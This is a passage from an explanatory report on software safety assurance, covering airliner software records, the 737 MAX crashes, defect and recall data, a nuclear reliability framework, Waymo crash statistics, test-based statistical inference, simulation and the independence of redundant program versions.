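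The assumption has a clearer advantage when an AI controls something and a simple barrier is available. Makers often want to retrain a network after it goes on sale, and since December 2022 US law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, so a maker who follows the plan doesn't have to apply again for each one. This could be risky, since the FDA wrote in 2005 that most software problems in the field seemed to occur in devices whose software had changed since the agency reviewed it. But if a pump's safety depends on a mechanical valve, and the maker has assumed all along that the dosing network always fails, retraining can't make the network worse than the safety calculation assumes.

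## Whether strict development predicts a low failure rate

A pump maker can put a mechanical valve between the software and the patient. Airliner makers often have no such barrier, so they rely more on careful development. This makes sense if strictly developed programs fail much less often than others. Engineers have followed strict rules for decades, and records of past failures could show whether this is true, but most of them omit the hours of use, the development method, or both.

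### The safety record of airliners

The best evidence for strict development comes from aviation. Daniels and Tudor report that software developed to DO-178B or its successor DO-178C has never caused the loss of an airliner in passenger service by failing to implement its requirements correctly. They describe the exposure as 27,012 commercial jets (Boeing's figure for the world fleet) and nearly 30 years of service since 1992, but don't give flight hours.

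If all those jets had flown 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would have logged about 2.4 billion hours. If there were no losses in that time, the 3/p rule would give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1.2×10⁻⁹ per hour. The true exposure is smaller, because the fleet used to be smaller and some aircraft have software older than DO-178B. The Airbus A320, for example, entered service in 1988. But even a quarter of those hours would support a very low rate, below 5×10⁻⁹ per hour.

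This is a rate of lost aircraft, though, not of dangerous software failures. Pilots and backup systems can often prevent a wrong command from causing a crash, and Daniels and Tudor acknowledge that software has contributed to a small number of accidents and in-flight upsets. There is also no comparison group, because no airline flies similar jets with critical software written to less strict rules. The record shows that the rules, backups and pilots work well together, but we can't tell from it how much the rules contribute.

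### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019. In both cases a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air had failed. The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by trimming the aircraft fully nose-down. Daniels and Tudor leave both crashes out of their count because the MCAS software met its requirements.

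For the same reason, they leave out the A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw and another that overran in São Paulo in 2007. One of the São Paulo aircraft's thrust reversers was known to be out of order, and the pilot pulled only the other engine's lever into reverse. A requirement kept either reverser from deploying unless both levers were at idle or reverse.

Leaving these accidents out is fair when judging whether DO-178C makes code match its requirements, but an estimate of how often control software will cause danger should include them, because a mistake in the specification is a systematic failure under IEC 61508. Daniels and Tudor want developers to concentrate on getting the requirements right. If strict development includes that work, MCAS is a case in which it failed.

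Putting the four accidents back gives about 1.6×10⁻⁹ losses per hour on the generous estimate, with a 95 percent upper limit of 3.8×10⁻⁹. The fleet-wide average is still excellent. But two of the four accidents, less than five months apart, involved the MAX, a new model with a small share of the world's flying hours. An airline that buys an aircraft gets one particular set of programs, which may be far worse than the average.

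It can also be hard to decide which accidents to leave out. Jackson, in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, gives a simplified account of Warsaw in which the software allowed reverse thrust only if the wheels were turning. The designers wanted to prevent reverse thrust in the air, and used turning wheels as the sign that the aircraft had landed. On the wet runway the aircraft aquaplaned and the wheels did not turn, so the software blocked reverse thrust. If the requirement had been to allow reverse thrust whenever the aircraft was on the ground, the same code would have violated it, and Daniels and Tudor would have had to count the accident.

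The distinction does not work for the truck's person-detector, because its training images stand in for a requirement. If it misses a mechanic on the floor, engineers can disagree about whether the detector or the images are at fault. A useful service record for learned components would therefore have to include every dangerous failure, whatever its cause.

### Studies of development practices

A US National Research Council committee concluded in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) that a better process can lead to better software, but that the correlation is too weak to serve as evidence that a program is dependable. A factory that makes identical screws can test a sample to judge the rest, but software developers rarely make the same thing twice, so one program's success is weak evidence about the next. The committee added that even an organisation with the best process can produce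 seriously flawed software.

It also stated that situations the specification left out or handled wrongly cause far more failures than simple coding errors do, and often more serious ones. If that is right, Daniels and Tudor's count omits the most important kind of failure.

Jackson's article draws heavily on the same inquiry, so it is not independent support, but it explains why the evidence is so limited. US road-safety officials keep records of every fatal crash, about 40,000 a year, and researchers have used them to link deaths to design features such as the stiff, high chassis of pickup trucks. The software industry has almost nothing like this. Jackson notes that studies have not yet confirmed the benefits of one of DO-178B's most expensive requirements, which is to test that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. However, some companies can use their own past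 data to predict defect rates within a family of products. A manufacturer that has made 20 similar truck controllers might be able to do this.

Strict methods can still be useful without a proven link to a low failure rate. In a 2018 trial that Daniels and Tudor describe, researchers planted 48 errors in the requirements and designs of six car functions. Three people looked for them separately, one by manual review and two with different software tools. All three found all 48, and a formal-methods tool from Tudor's company found a 49th that nobody had planted. The tool was also 60 to 80 percent faster. These results are a good reason to buy the tool, but the trial did not measure how often the finished software would fail.

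### From defects to failure rates

Strict methods seem to reduce the number of defects. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, reports that good practice at the time left less than one defect per thousand lines of delivered code. Praxis High Integrity Systems, a company that used mathematically rigorous methods, recorded 0.22 defects per thousand lines in a 27,000-line helicopter landing aid (about six defects) and 0.04 in a 100,000-line smart-card project (about four).

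Estimating a failure rate from defects requires knowing how often each defect causes a failure. The best-known data come from Edward Adams, who analysed design errors that IBM's customers reported between 1975 and 1980. According to Ladkin, a third of the reports concerned faults that would cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months of operation, or 5,000 years. Customers came across such rare faults because so many of them ran the same software. Across 10,000 machines, a fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years of operation would cause about two failures a year.

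A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years has a failure rate of about 2.3×10⁻⁸ per hour. If every failure were dangerous, a program with four such faults would just meet SIL 3 and a program with six would miss it. The most troublesome faults in Adams's data each caused a failure about every 19 months, or 7×10⁻⁵ per hour, and a single fault like that would keep a program from meeting even SIL 1. So even a program with as few defects as Praxis's could meet SIL 3 or fail to meet SIL 1, depending on which defects are left.

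Ladkin concludes from the same data that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures. That doesn't follow, because rare faults cause few failures. If 33 out of 100 faults each cause one failure every 5,000 years, together they cause one about every 150 years, whereas a single troublesome fault causes one every 19 months.

Adams's data give some support to both sides. A program can contain many faults and still seldom fail, which makes it easier to believe that careful developers achieve very low failure rates. But careful work helps little if it misses the few faults that cause most failures, and Adams's data, which come from commercial software of the 1970s, can't show whether strict development tends to remove those faults first.

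### Recalls and incident reports

Medical devices provide a larger set of known software faults. Wallace and Kuhn (1999), in *Software Quality Lessons from Medical Device Failure Data*, studied recalls reported to the FDA. Between 1983 and 1991, software caused 165 of 2,792 recalls, or 6 percent. By 1997 there had been 383 software recalls in all, none involving death or serious injury. Of the 342 faults recorded in enough detail to classify, 43 percent were mistakes in logic, 24 percent were mistakes in calculation, and 6 percent were unforeseen effects of a change.

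Only 4 percent were recorded as requirements faults, but this may be an undercount because the recall notices seldom traced a problem back to its origin. When a device mishandled two simultaneous events, Wallace and Kuhn usually recorded a logic fault, although the requirements may never have mentioned the combination. The low figure therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the view that requirements are the main source of faults.

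They suggest ways to prevent or detect each kind of fault, but they could not find out whether the manufacturers had already used these methods. They also had no figures for how many devices were in use, or for how long. The recalls show that faulty software reached the market, but not whether the stricter manufacturers had fewer recalls.

Nuclear plants report failures more systematically, but the same figures are missing. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) reviewed 1,580 reports that US plants sent to their regulator from 2016 to 2023 and found 43 events involving digital controls, 20 of them related to software. Nineteen of the 43 led to an unexpected reactor shutdown, which is usually a failure in the safe direction.

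A broader industry database, covering 1997 to 2023, contained 636 possible failures of digital equipment, of which 178 involved software. In 109 of these, nobody had recorded the cause. More than half of the 636 concerned radiation monitors and plant computers, many of which only display information. The databases do not consistently give operating hours or how many times each device had to act. Without those figures, twenty software events could mean one failure in a thousand demands or one in ten million, so Liu and colleagues do not calculate failure rates.

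### Idaho's attempt to calculate a probability

With so few records of failures, some engineers try to calculate the probability from the development work itself. The most detailed attempt is a framework for nuclear digital controls from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Its main tool for software without test data is called BAHAMAS, and works like this:

1. The analyst lists the tasks in each stage of development, from the first concept to installation and maintenance, and gives each task a probability of human error.
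2. The analyst grades the reviews, based on how many there were and how much of a standard checklist they covered.
3. A formula converts the grade into the share of mistakes that survive review.
4. The tool divides the surviving mistakes into types, such as wrong algorithms or missing checks, and estimates how often each type leads to the failure in question.
5. It adds up the results to get a probability of failure.

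In *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, Bao, Shorthill and colleagues (2022) try this on a reactor shutdown system. They study the failure of a processor to send the shutdown signal when it should.

The human-error figures come from a handbook on nuclear plant operators. For example, Bao and colleagues treat defining the purpose of a software project as equivalent to a control-room team diagnosing an abnormal event within an hour, a task with a median error probability of one in 10,000. Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024) report finding no human-error method designed for software development in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*. The data on types of defect come largely from three open-source database programs, MongoDB, HBase and Cassandra. A researcher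 had to read about 1,000 defect reports to work out which types lead to which failures, and some of the resulting proportions are uncertain by more than 100 percent.

The table gives the calculated probability that the processor does not send the signal.

| Quality of reviews | With low human-error values | With mean values | With high values | SIL band of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 6.7×10⁻⁴ | 1.5×10⁻³ | 2.9×10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
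| High | 9.2×10⁻⁵ | 2.1×10⁻⁴ | 4.0×10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| Excellent | 2.3×10⁻⁷ | 5.2×10⁻⁷ | 9.9×10⁻⁷ | Better than the SIL 4 limit |

Bao and colleagues use the middle figure, 2.1×10⁻⁴, because they assume that safety-critical software gets high-quality reviews. The result changes by a factor of about four between the low and high human-error values, but by a factor of about 2,900 between medium and excellent reviews. It therefore depends almost entirely on the review grade and the formula that converts that grade into a number.

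That formula is an assumption. In the 2024 version, the share of mistakes that survive is

e^(−4 × checklist coverage × number of reviews)

With full coverage, one review leaves 1.8 percent of the mistakes, two leave 0.03 percent, and three leave 0.0006 percent. The third reviewer therefore catches 98 percent of what the first two missed. This is very optimistic, because if the truck's requirements never mention ramps, three reviewers who check the code against them will probably all miss the same fault. Shorthill and colleagues acknowledge that another curve might be better, and that their results do not include the uncertainty from the choice of curve.

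The results are also hard to reconcile with the defects found in good software. The error probabilities for the five stages add up to 0.27, and the published figures are consistent with a fraction e⁻⁶ of mistakes surviving high-quality reviews. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about one in 1,500 that any mistake remains, yet Praxis's careful work left four to six defects per program.

Shorthill and colleagues also assume that every remaining defect will cause a failure, so their estimate doesn't depend on how people use the software. BAHAMAS would give the truck's ramp fault the same figure in a factory with no ramp as in one where trucks use a ramp all day.

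If test results are available, the laboratory uses a different tool, ORCAS. In one example, 26,799 tests of similar nuclear components had found 23 defects. Bao and colleagues derive a total failure probability of 8.6×10⁻⁴, which is the share of tests that revealed a defect (23 divided by 26,799). This share would be the probability of failure in service only if the tests had resembled real use and nobody had corrected the defects afterwards.

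### Shared failures and expert judgement

A reactor shutdown system has several copies of each processor, so analysts using the framework also have to estimate how often copies fail together. They use a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that affect a whole group at once. They score eight features, including the diversity of the software, the similarity of the inputs and the safety culture, and a weighted sum of the scores gives a beta between 0.001 and 0.999. The Idaho team adapted the weights from a method for hardware, using its own judgement of what matters most for software.

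The result is plausible for the eight processors that decide whether to shut down, because almost all of the 2.1×10⁻⁴ comes from failures that affect either all eight or the pair in one division of the plant. But the method attributes 43 percent of the software failures in the vote-counting processors to one processor alone, even though these processors have identical software and receive identical inputs. Deterministic programs with the same input and internal state fail together, as the two computers on Ariane 5 did.

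Industry experts reviewed the framework in 2023, and Bao and colleagues compared their formula for reviews with the one in the operators' handbook. The two formulas agreed fairly well, but both are models of human error. A real test would compare predicted failure rates with those of software in service, and the nuclear databases lack the figures needed to do this. Bao and colleagues state that their results are demonstrations based on very limited information, not assessments of real systems. The framework may still help a designer see which shared failures matter most, but the probabilities it produces are not evidence that strict development achieves those failure rates.

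### What data would settle the question

Learned components are unlikely to have a service record like the airliners' yet, because the AI standards are new or still unfinished. *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) describes the use of advanced digital systems in the nuclear industry as sparse. Shorthill and colleagues include a method for machine-learning control, but their case study is based on an experimental reactor, not on failures in service.

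In about four months, a fleet of 10,000 trucks could collect enough failure-free hours to support a failure rate below 10⁻⁷, but only if somebody noticed every miss and the manufacturer did not retrain the detector during that time. Valiaveedu suggests a table that records a network's failures separately for each range of inputs, but so far it is only an empty template. An engineer could count the truck's failures separately for bright and dim aisles, then reweight the counts for a new factory.

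Even a perfect record for one detector would be weak evidence about the process that produced it. To test the process, researchers need many programs developed to different levels of strictness. For each program, they need a record of the hours of use and all dangerous failures, including those caused by bad requirements. The 3/p rule applies here too, with programs in place of demands. To show with 95 percent confidence that a process produces a badly flawed program less than once in 100 times, researchers would need about 300 programs from that process, none of them badly flawed.

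An industry could take decades to produce 300 comparable hand-written programs. Training is easier to repeat, because a developer can run the same procedure 300 times from different random starting points and test every resulting detector. This would show how much the detectors vary by chance, but it would not reveal a gap in the training images, because all 300 detectors would have learned from the same images.

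## Whether evidence from testing holds in real operation

A gap in the training images may stay hidden until the detector is used around people at work. Engineers who measure a failure probability by testing therefore have to show that their result still applies in service, where conditions may differ from the tests and the software may have changed. Self-driving cars provide the best evidence on this question because they have covered hundreds of millions of miles with learned components in control, and US operators must report their crashes to the federal government.

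### How many miles a safety claim takes

Kalra and Paddock of RAND estimated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues set out the calculation in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/p rule, where p is the death rate per mile, 275 million miles without a death would show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

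Showing a small improvement takes much longer. If a car's true death rate is 20 percent below the human rate, it has to drive about 5 billion miles to show that it is safer than human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 fatal events and the car about 43. Chance could easily produce or hide a 20 percent difference over a much shorter distance.

In the conference talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) recalls that people considered these distances infeasible and looked for other methods. One company has since driven almost as far as the first estimate requires.

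### What driverless cars have shown so far

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five US urban areas. The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 183 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

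The human injury rate is partly an estimate. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the rate to allow for the 32 percent that go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

About 3 crashes seriously injured or killed somebody, compared with an expected 58. A count this small is uncertain, but even the 95 percent upper limit, about 8 crashes, is far below 58.

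Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of US car insurers, published a study in July 2026 that reached a similar conclusion from less data (announced in IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). They read crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), this left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower (Axios, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, 2026), close to Waymo's own figure of 82 percent.

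Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the average human-driven fleet used for comparison includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that overall figures can understate rare and awkward cases. Neither objection negates the injury reduction, but both matter more in the harder comparison between the learned software and an alert driver in a new car.

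At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal events in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would only just support the claim that Waymo's cars are no deadlier. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately. If one of the three serious crashes was fatal, the distance needed to support that claim rises to about 435 million miles, and if all three were, to about 711 million. The 2013 rate also covers freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out, so it is only a rough benchmark for city streets.

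Results for individual cities also need careful interpretation. In Atlanta, Waymo lists 100 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance and would have none about 15 percent of the time.

| Claim about Waymo's cars | Evidence up to June 2026 | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
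| Fewer injury crashes than local drivers | About 183, against 1,024 expected | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Fewer serious or fatal crashes | About 3, against 58 expected | Yes, though the size of the reduction is uncertain |
| Fewer deaths | About 3 expected from human drivers, with no separate count for Waymo | Not yet |
| Fewer serious crashes in Atlanta | None, against 1.9 expected | Not yet |
| Fewer crashes in snow or on freeways | No miles in the comparison | No |

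### How prior evidence changes the distance

Zhao and colleagues apply conservative Bayesian inference to the same problem, so that an assessor can count evidence from before the road tests. The assessor states a confidence θ that the car meets an ambitious engineering goal ε, here a death rate 100 times lower than the human one. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the car either only just meets the goal or is only just worse than a human driver. The number of miles without a death that gives 95 percent confidence in the human rate p is then

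n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε)

The 19 is the ratio of 95 percent to 5 percent.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 476 million |
| 50 percent | 273 million |
| 90 percent | 69 million |

An assessor who thinks the system is as likely as not to meet the goal therefore needs almost the same driving distance as Kalra and Paddock calculated. Strong prior evidence reduces that distance by three-quarters, and weak prior evidence increases it.

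Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90 percent figure on a simpler safety subsystem that stops the car and contains no learned parts, because engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods. The figure would still be largely a matter of judgement, as it is for other software.

The method is also very sensitive to a single death. With 90 percent prior confidence, one death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This happens because the worst case can now give the good car the lowest death rate the assessor thinks possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at one in 10¹⁵ miles. A death in such a car would be extremely unlikely, so any death is strong evidence that the car is the bad one.

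Popov objects that this makes the method too brittle for practical use. In Popov's example, two accidents in 500 miles make its predictions too pessimistic to be useful. The objection is strong for cars, which will have some accidents however good they are. It matters less for a staged test of a factory truck, where developers would normally rework the system after one failure to stop anyway.

### A new place

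Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This is good evidence that the cars' performance carries over from one large, snow-free US city to another, at least for common injuries.

Other measures vary more between cities. In the IIHS figures listed by ConsumerAffairs (2026), Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent below it in San Francisco, and 4 percent above it in Austin, where the sample was small. A company that had tested only in Phoenix and expected the same reduction in San Francisco would have overestimated the reduction in these crashes.

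Popov thinks a single overall rate estimated in one place should not be applied in another. The alternative is to estimate a rate for each operating condition, such as a sunny day or heavy rain, and weight each rate by how often that condition occurs.

A developer who knows the accident rate in each condition can predict the overall rate for a new city from its mix of conditions. The predicted rate can rise even when the car has no accidents. One of Popov's hypothetical cars drives 100 miles without an accident, but 45 of those miles are in the most dangerous of five conditions, where the assessor had expected about 10. With Popov's starting figures, the predicted rate rises from 2.3 to 3.0 accidents per thousand miles. An assessor who counted only total miles and accidents would have become more confident in the car's safety. The method works only for conditions that somebody has thought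 of and recorded.

### A new software version

Waymo decides whether each software release is safe enough before deploying it, using a safety case that is separate from its crash record. It uses the road data later to check that approval process. The 271 million miles are therefore a record of the company's cars and its way of approving software over several years, and the current release has driven only some of them.

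According to Zhao and colleagues, miles driven by an old version count in full for a new one only if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support a claim with 95 percent confidence given a strong prior. The table shows how many miles the new version must then drive, also without a death, to support the same claim. The same figures apply to an unchanged car that moves to a new city.

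| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | None |
| 99 percent | About 19 million |
| 80 percent | About 170 million |

Even a 1 percent doubt that the new version is no worse than the old one requires more than a quarter of the original distance. At 80 percent confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. This seemingly absurd result arises because the assessor had a 90 percent belief that the old version met the engineering goal, but has only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

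Beyond some point, more miles driven by the old version weaken the case for the new one. If the old version drives a very long distance without a death, the worst case is that it was exceptionally safe and the new version is an exception to the rule that new versions are no worse.

Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for a series of successes, an assessor with no earlier opinion would need to see 98 similar updates in a row, none of which made the car worse, to be 99 percent confident that an update did no harm. Road data can reveal a bad update, but only if the change is large. Clubic reports that Waymo's cars added 50 million miles in the three months to June 2026. At that pace, a release that doubled the rate of injury crashes would probably stand out after about 12 million miles, or three weeks. Detecting a 20 percent increase would take about 250 million miles, or 15 months, and the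 company would almost certainly have replaced the release by then.

Even a release that stayed in use unchanged would take more than 16 months to collect the 275 million miles needed to support a claim about deaths. So a claim about the death rate of one release depends almost entirely on the argument that updates do no harm.

Developers can strengthen that argument by keeping part of the system unchanged. If a simple stopping subsystem catches most dangerous errors, the car's overall failure rate may stay much the same while developers retrain the network. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation, because a retrained network makes different errors, and the subsystem may be worse at catching them. A common shortcut is to extrapolate from the falling number of times that human safety drivers take over. That trend is useful for planning, but Zhao and colleagues would not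 base a safety decision on it.

### Tests that succeed or fail together

All these distances assume that one mile's outcome doesn't affect the next. Suppose the truck's camera fails in low winter sun, and the testers stage their 50,000 stops over five weeks in June. The truck would pass every test and then fail repeatedly in December, because the 50,000 stops are in effect one test of one season.

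Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe a system whose test results may depend on one another by using two probabilities: x, the overall probability of failure, and the probability that one failure is followed by another. If the second probability is 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test, and its chance of passing them all is 1 − x, however many there are. A system with a failure probability slightly above 10⁻⁴ can therefore have almost a 99.99 percent chance of passing any number of tests.

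Even a slight suspicion that failures tend to occur together can greatly weaken the evidence from testing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers a system that has passed 100,000 tests and whose engineering goal is a failure probability of 10⁻⁵. An assessor who is sure that the tests are independent can be 99 percent confident that the failure probability is below 4.7×10⁻⁵. If the assessor sees a 0.35 percent chance that failures tend to occur together, the 99 percent bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

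Beyond some point, further successful tests make a cautious assessor less confident, because they suggest that the system's failures are clustered rather than rare and independent. A system with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each demand has only a 37 percent chance of passing 100,000 tests. A system that fails on 10 percent of demands, but always in one long run, has a 90 percent chance. After a million tests, the first system's chance of having passed them all is about 0.005 percent, while the second's is still 90 percent.

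A long run of successes doesn't lower confidence if the system might be completely free of faults, because that could explain the run. This doesn't help with the truck's detector. A few failures can also keep confidence from falling. A single failure among thousands of successes proves that the system doesn't always pass or always fail, which rules out the worst explanation for the successes, but the testers then need many more successes to make up for the failure.

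Testers can improve on the worst case by spreading the tests over seasons, shifts and sites, so that no single condition lasts through all of them. They can also run a detector they know is bad through the same test, to check that the equipment records its failures. The driverless taxis have already done some of this spreading, because they have driven in five urban areas over several years. But none of those areas gets much snow, so their millions of successes, like the truck's tests in June, are little evidence of how they would perform on it.

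### Simulation

A simulator can produce rare situations on demand. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven over 20 million miles on public roads and over 10 billion in simulation, or about 500 simulated miles for each real one.

The larger gain comes from choosing what to simulate. Suppose a mechanic is lying on the floor in one of every 10,000 approaches by the truck. A test with 50,000 random approaches would include about five such mechanics. Developers can instead simulate 10,000 approaches to a mechanic on the floor. If the truck fails to stop in 200 of them, this situation contributes

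1/10,000 × 200/10,000 = 2×10⁻⁶

to the overall failure probability. Random testing would need 100 million approaches to include as many mechanics. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

Both factors can be wrong. If mechanics lie on the floor five times as often as the developers think, the contribution is five times as large. The other factor depends on the simulator, and the dangerous mistakes are the ones in which the simulated truck stops and a real one would not. Popov considers these missed accidents particularly problematic. They add directly to the estimate:

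real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + share of approaches in which only the real truck fails

The software's target in the fenced aisle is 6×10⁻⁵, so the last term has to be smaller than that. By the 3/p rule, showing this directly takes 50,000 real approaches, each compared with a simulation of the same approach. That many real approaches would have been enough to test the truck without a simulator.

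Validating a simulator for rare situations takes far fewer real tests than for ordinary ones. If 30 real approaches to a dummy on the floor all agree with the simulator, we can be 95 percent confident that the two disagree in fewer than 10 percent of such cases. Since the situation arises in one approach in 10,000, this part of the simulator's error adds at most 10⁻⁵ per approach. A simulator is therefore useful for studying failures in rare situations, but it is a poor way to prove that ordinary situations rarely lead to failure.

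A small error in a model's input can also cause a large error in its result. Popov describes work with Intel Labs that calculates the chance of a motorway accident from how often hazards arise and how the car responds. The model uses a rate of about 197 hazards an hour, taken from drone recordings of German traffic. The chance of an accident in about 9,100 hours stays below 4 percent if hazards that the car recognises at once never lead to an accident, but it is about 80 percent if one in a million of them does. Nobody could estimate that input from the available data, so the researchers tried a range of values, which helps in working out how good a component has to be but doesn't show how good it is.

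Regulators have begun to rely on tests of selected scenarios. According to Popov, EU certification of cars will use a set of scenarios supplied by the regulator. The manufacturer can run them on a road, on a test track or in a simulator. This mainly assumes that a car that copes with difficult scenarios will also cope with easy ones. Popov finds it unclear what safety claim a pass would support, or with how much confidence, and knows of no work on the risk of leaving out an important scenario.

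### A machine without a fleet

Few factory machines will ever accumulate as much operating time as Waymo's fleet, and even that total is modest by the standards of functional safety. At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, Waymo's 271 million miles amount to about 18 million hours. Showing that a system meets SIL 3 takes at least 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. A manufacturer with 20 trucks running day and night would need about 170 years to accumulate that many hours.

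Staged tests are the obvious substitute, and testers can protect themselves against getting the mix of situations wrong. If they sort the situations into kinds and see no failures, then with 95 percent confidence

failure probability < 3 × the largest value of (share in real use ÷ number of tests)

where the comparison runs over all the kinds. Suppose the testers believe that 0.1 percent of the people in the aisle will be lying down, and use a lying dummy in 50 of the 50,000 approaches. The bound is 6×10⁻⁵, as required. If the true share is 1 percent, the bound is ten times worse. With another 450 approaches to a lying dummy, which take less than eight hours, the target would hold even then.

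This is probably the cheapest improvement a small manufacturer can make. It also makes retraining easier. An automated test rig can repeat the whole series for each new version, so the manufacturer doesn't need to argue that the new detector is no worse than the old one. The tests can't cover a situation that is missing from the list.

Reviewers have to watch real use to find out how common such situations are. On an open factory floor, if 20 trucks each meet 40 people an hour, recording all the trucks for 63 hours captures about 50,000 encounters. If the reviewers find that every encounter fits a kind on the list, the missing kinds make up less than 6×10⁻⁵ of real use. The recordings would also show whether the detector misses people about as often as it did in the tests. If it still misses two in a thousand, the reviewers should find about 100 misses.

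A person appears in the fenced aisle only once in five years. The manufacturer can stage enough approaches to meet the target, but it will see too few real ones to learn what mix of people stray in. It has to estimate that mix from data collected elsewhere or rely on judgement.

On the open floor, by contrast, the manufacturer can observe the mix of encounters within days but cannot practically run enough tests to show the required failure rate. A limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, with 40 people an hour, allows only one failure in 400 million encounters. Showing this would take 1.2 billion staged approaches, or about 2,300 years at one a minute. A test of a few weeks can support a failure probability of about one in 10,000 per encounter for the detector, if the detector is that good. Some other protection has to reduce the probability of a dangerous failure by the remaining factor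 of 40,000.

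## Whether a monitor or second channel fails independently

A second channel could supply that factor of 40,000, but only if it works when the detector fails. Every approach to the problem adds redundancy when nobody can show that a single component is good enough. If two channels each fail on one demand in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), independently of each other, they fail together on one in 100 million (10⁻⁸). Testers can check each channel's rate with 30,000 failure-free demands, whereas checking the combined rate directly would take 300 million.

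### How a few shared failures cancel the gain

Now suppose that a small share β of each channel's failures has a cause that disables both channels at once, such as a requirement that both teams misread. If each channel fails with probability p, then

probability that both fail ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

The table gives the result for p = 10⁻⁴.

| Share of failures that affect both channels | Probability that both fail | Gain over one channel |
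|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁸ | 10,000-fold |
| 0.01 percent | 2×10⁻⁸ | 5,000-fold |
| 0.1 percent | 1.1×10⁻⁷ | About 900-fold |
| 1 percent | 1.0×10⁻⁶ | About 100-fold |
| 10 percent | 1.0×10⁻⁵ | About 10-fold |

If each channel fails once in 10,000 demands and 10 percent of those failures are shared, the second channel is still worth having, but the pair fails a thousand times more often than it would if the channels failed independently. To keep the pair's failure rate within twice the independent rate, the channels can share at most one failure in 10,000. Testers would need about 100 million demands just to see 10,000 failures of one channel, which is nearly enough to test the pair directly.

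*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives an example in which three programs vote on an answer once a second, and each is wrong once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two or more are wrong together about 10⁻⁸ times an hour. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² an hour. Experiments can't determine the actual rate, because to show that the system fails less than once in a billion runs, they would have to show that each pair of programs fails together less often than that.

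### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped that the teams would make unrelated mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

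Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs that decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran a million more. The correct answers came from a separate program that had already been through several million tests.

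Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

The results vary widely from pair to pair. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed on all of them, so using the Irvine program as a backup would have prevented none of those failures. Another pair failed together 15 times, compared with the 11 expected if their failures were independent. A company that orders two programs cannot know beforehand which kind of pair it will get.

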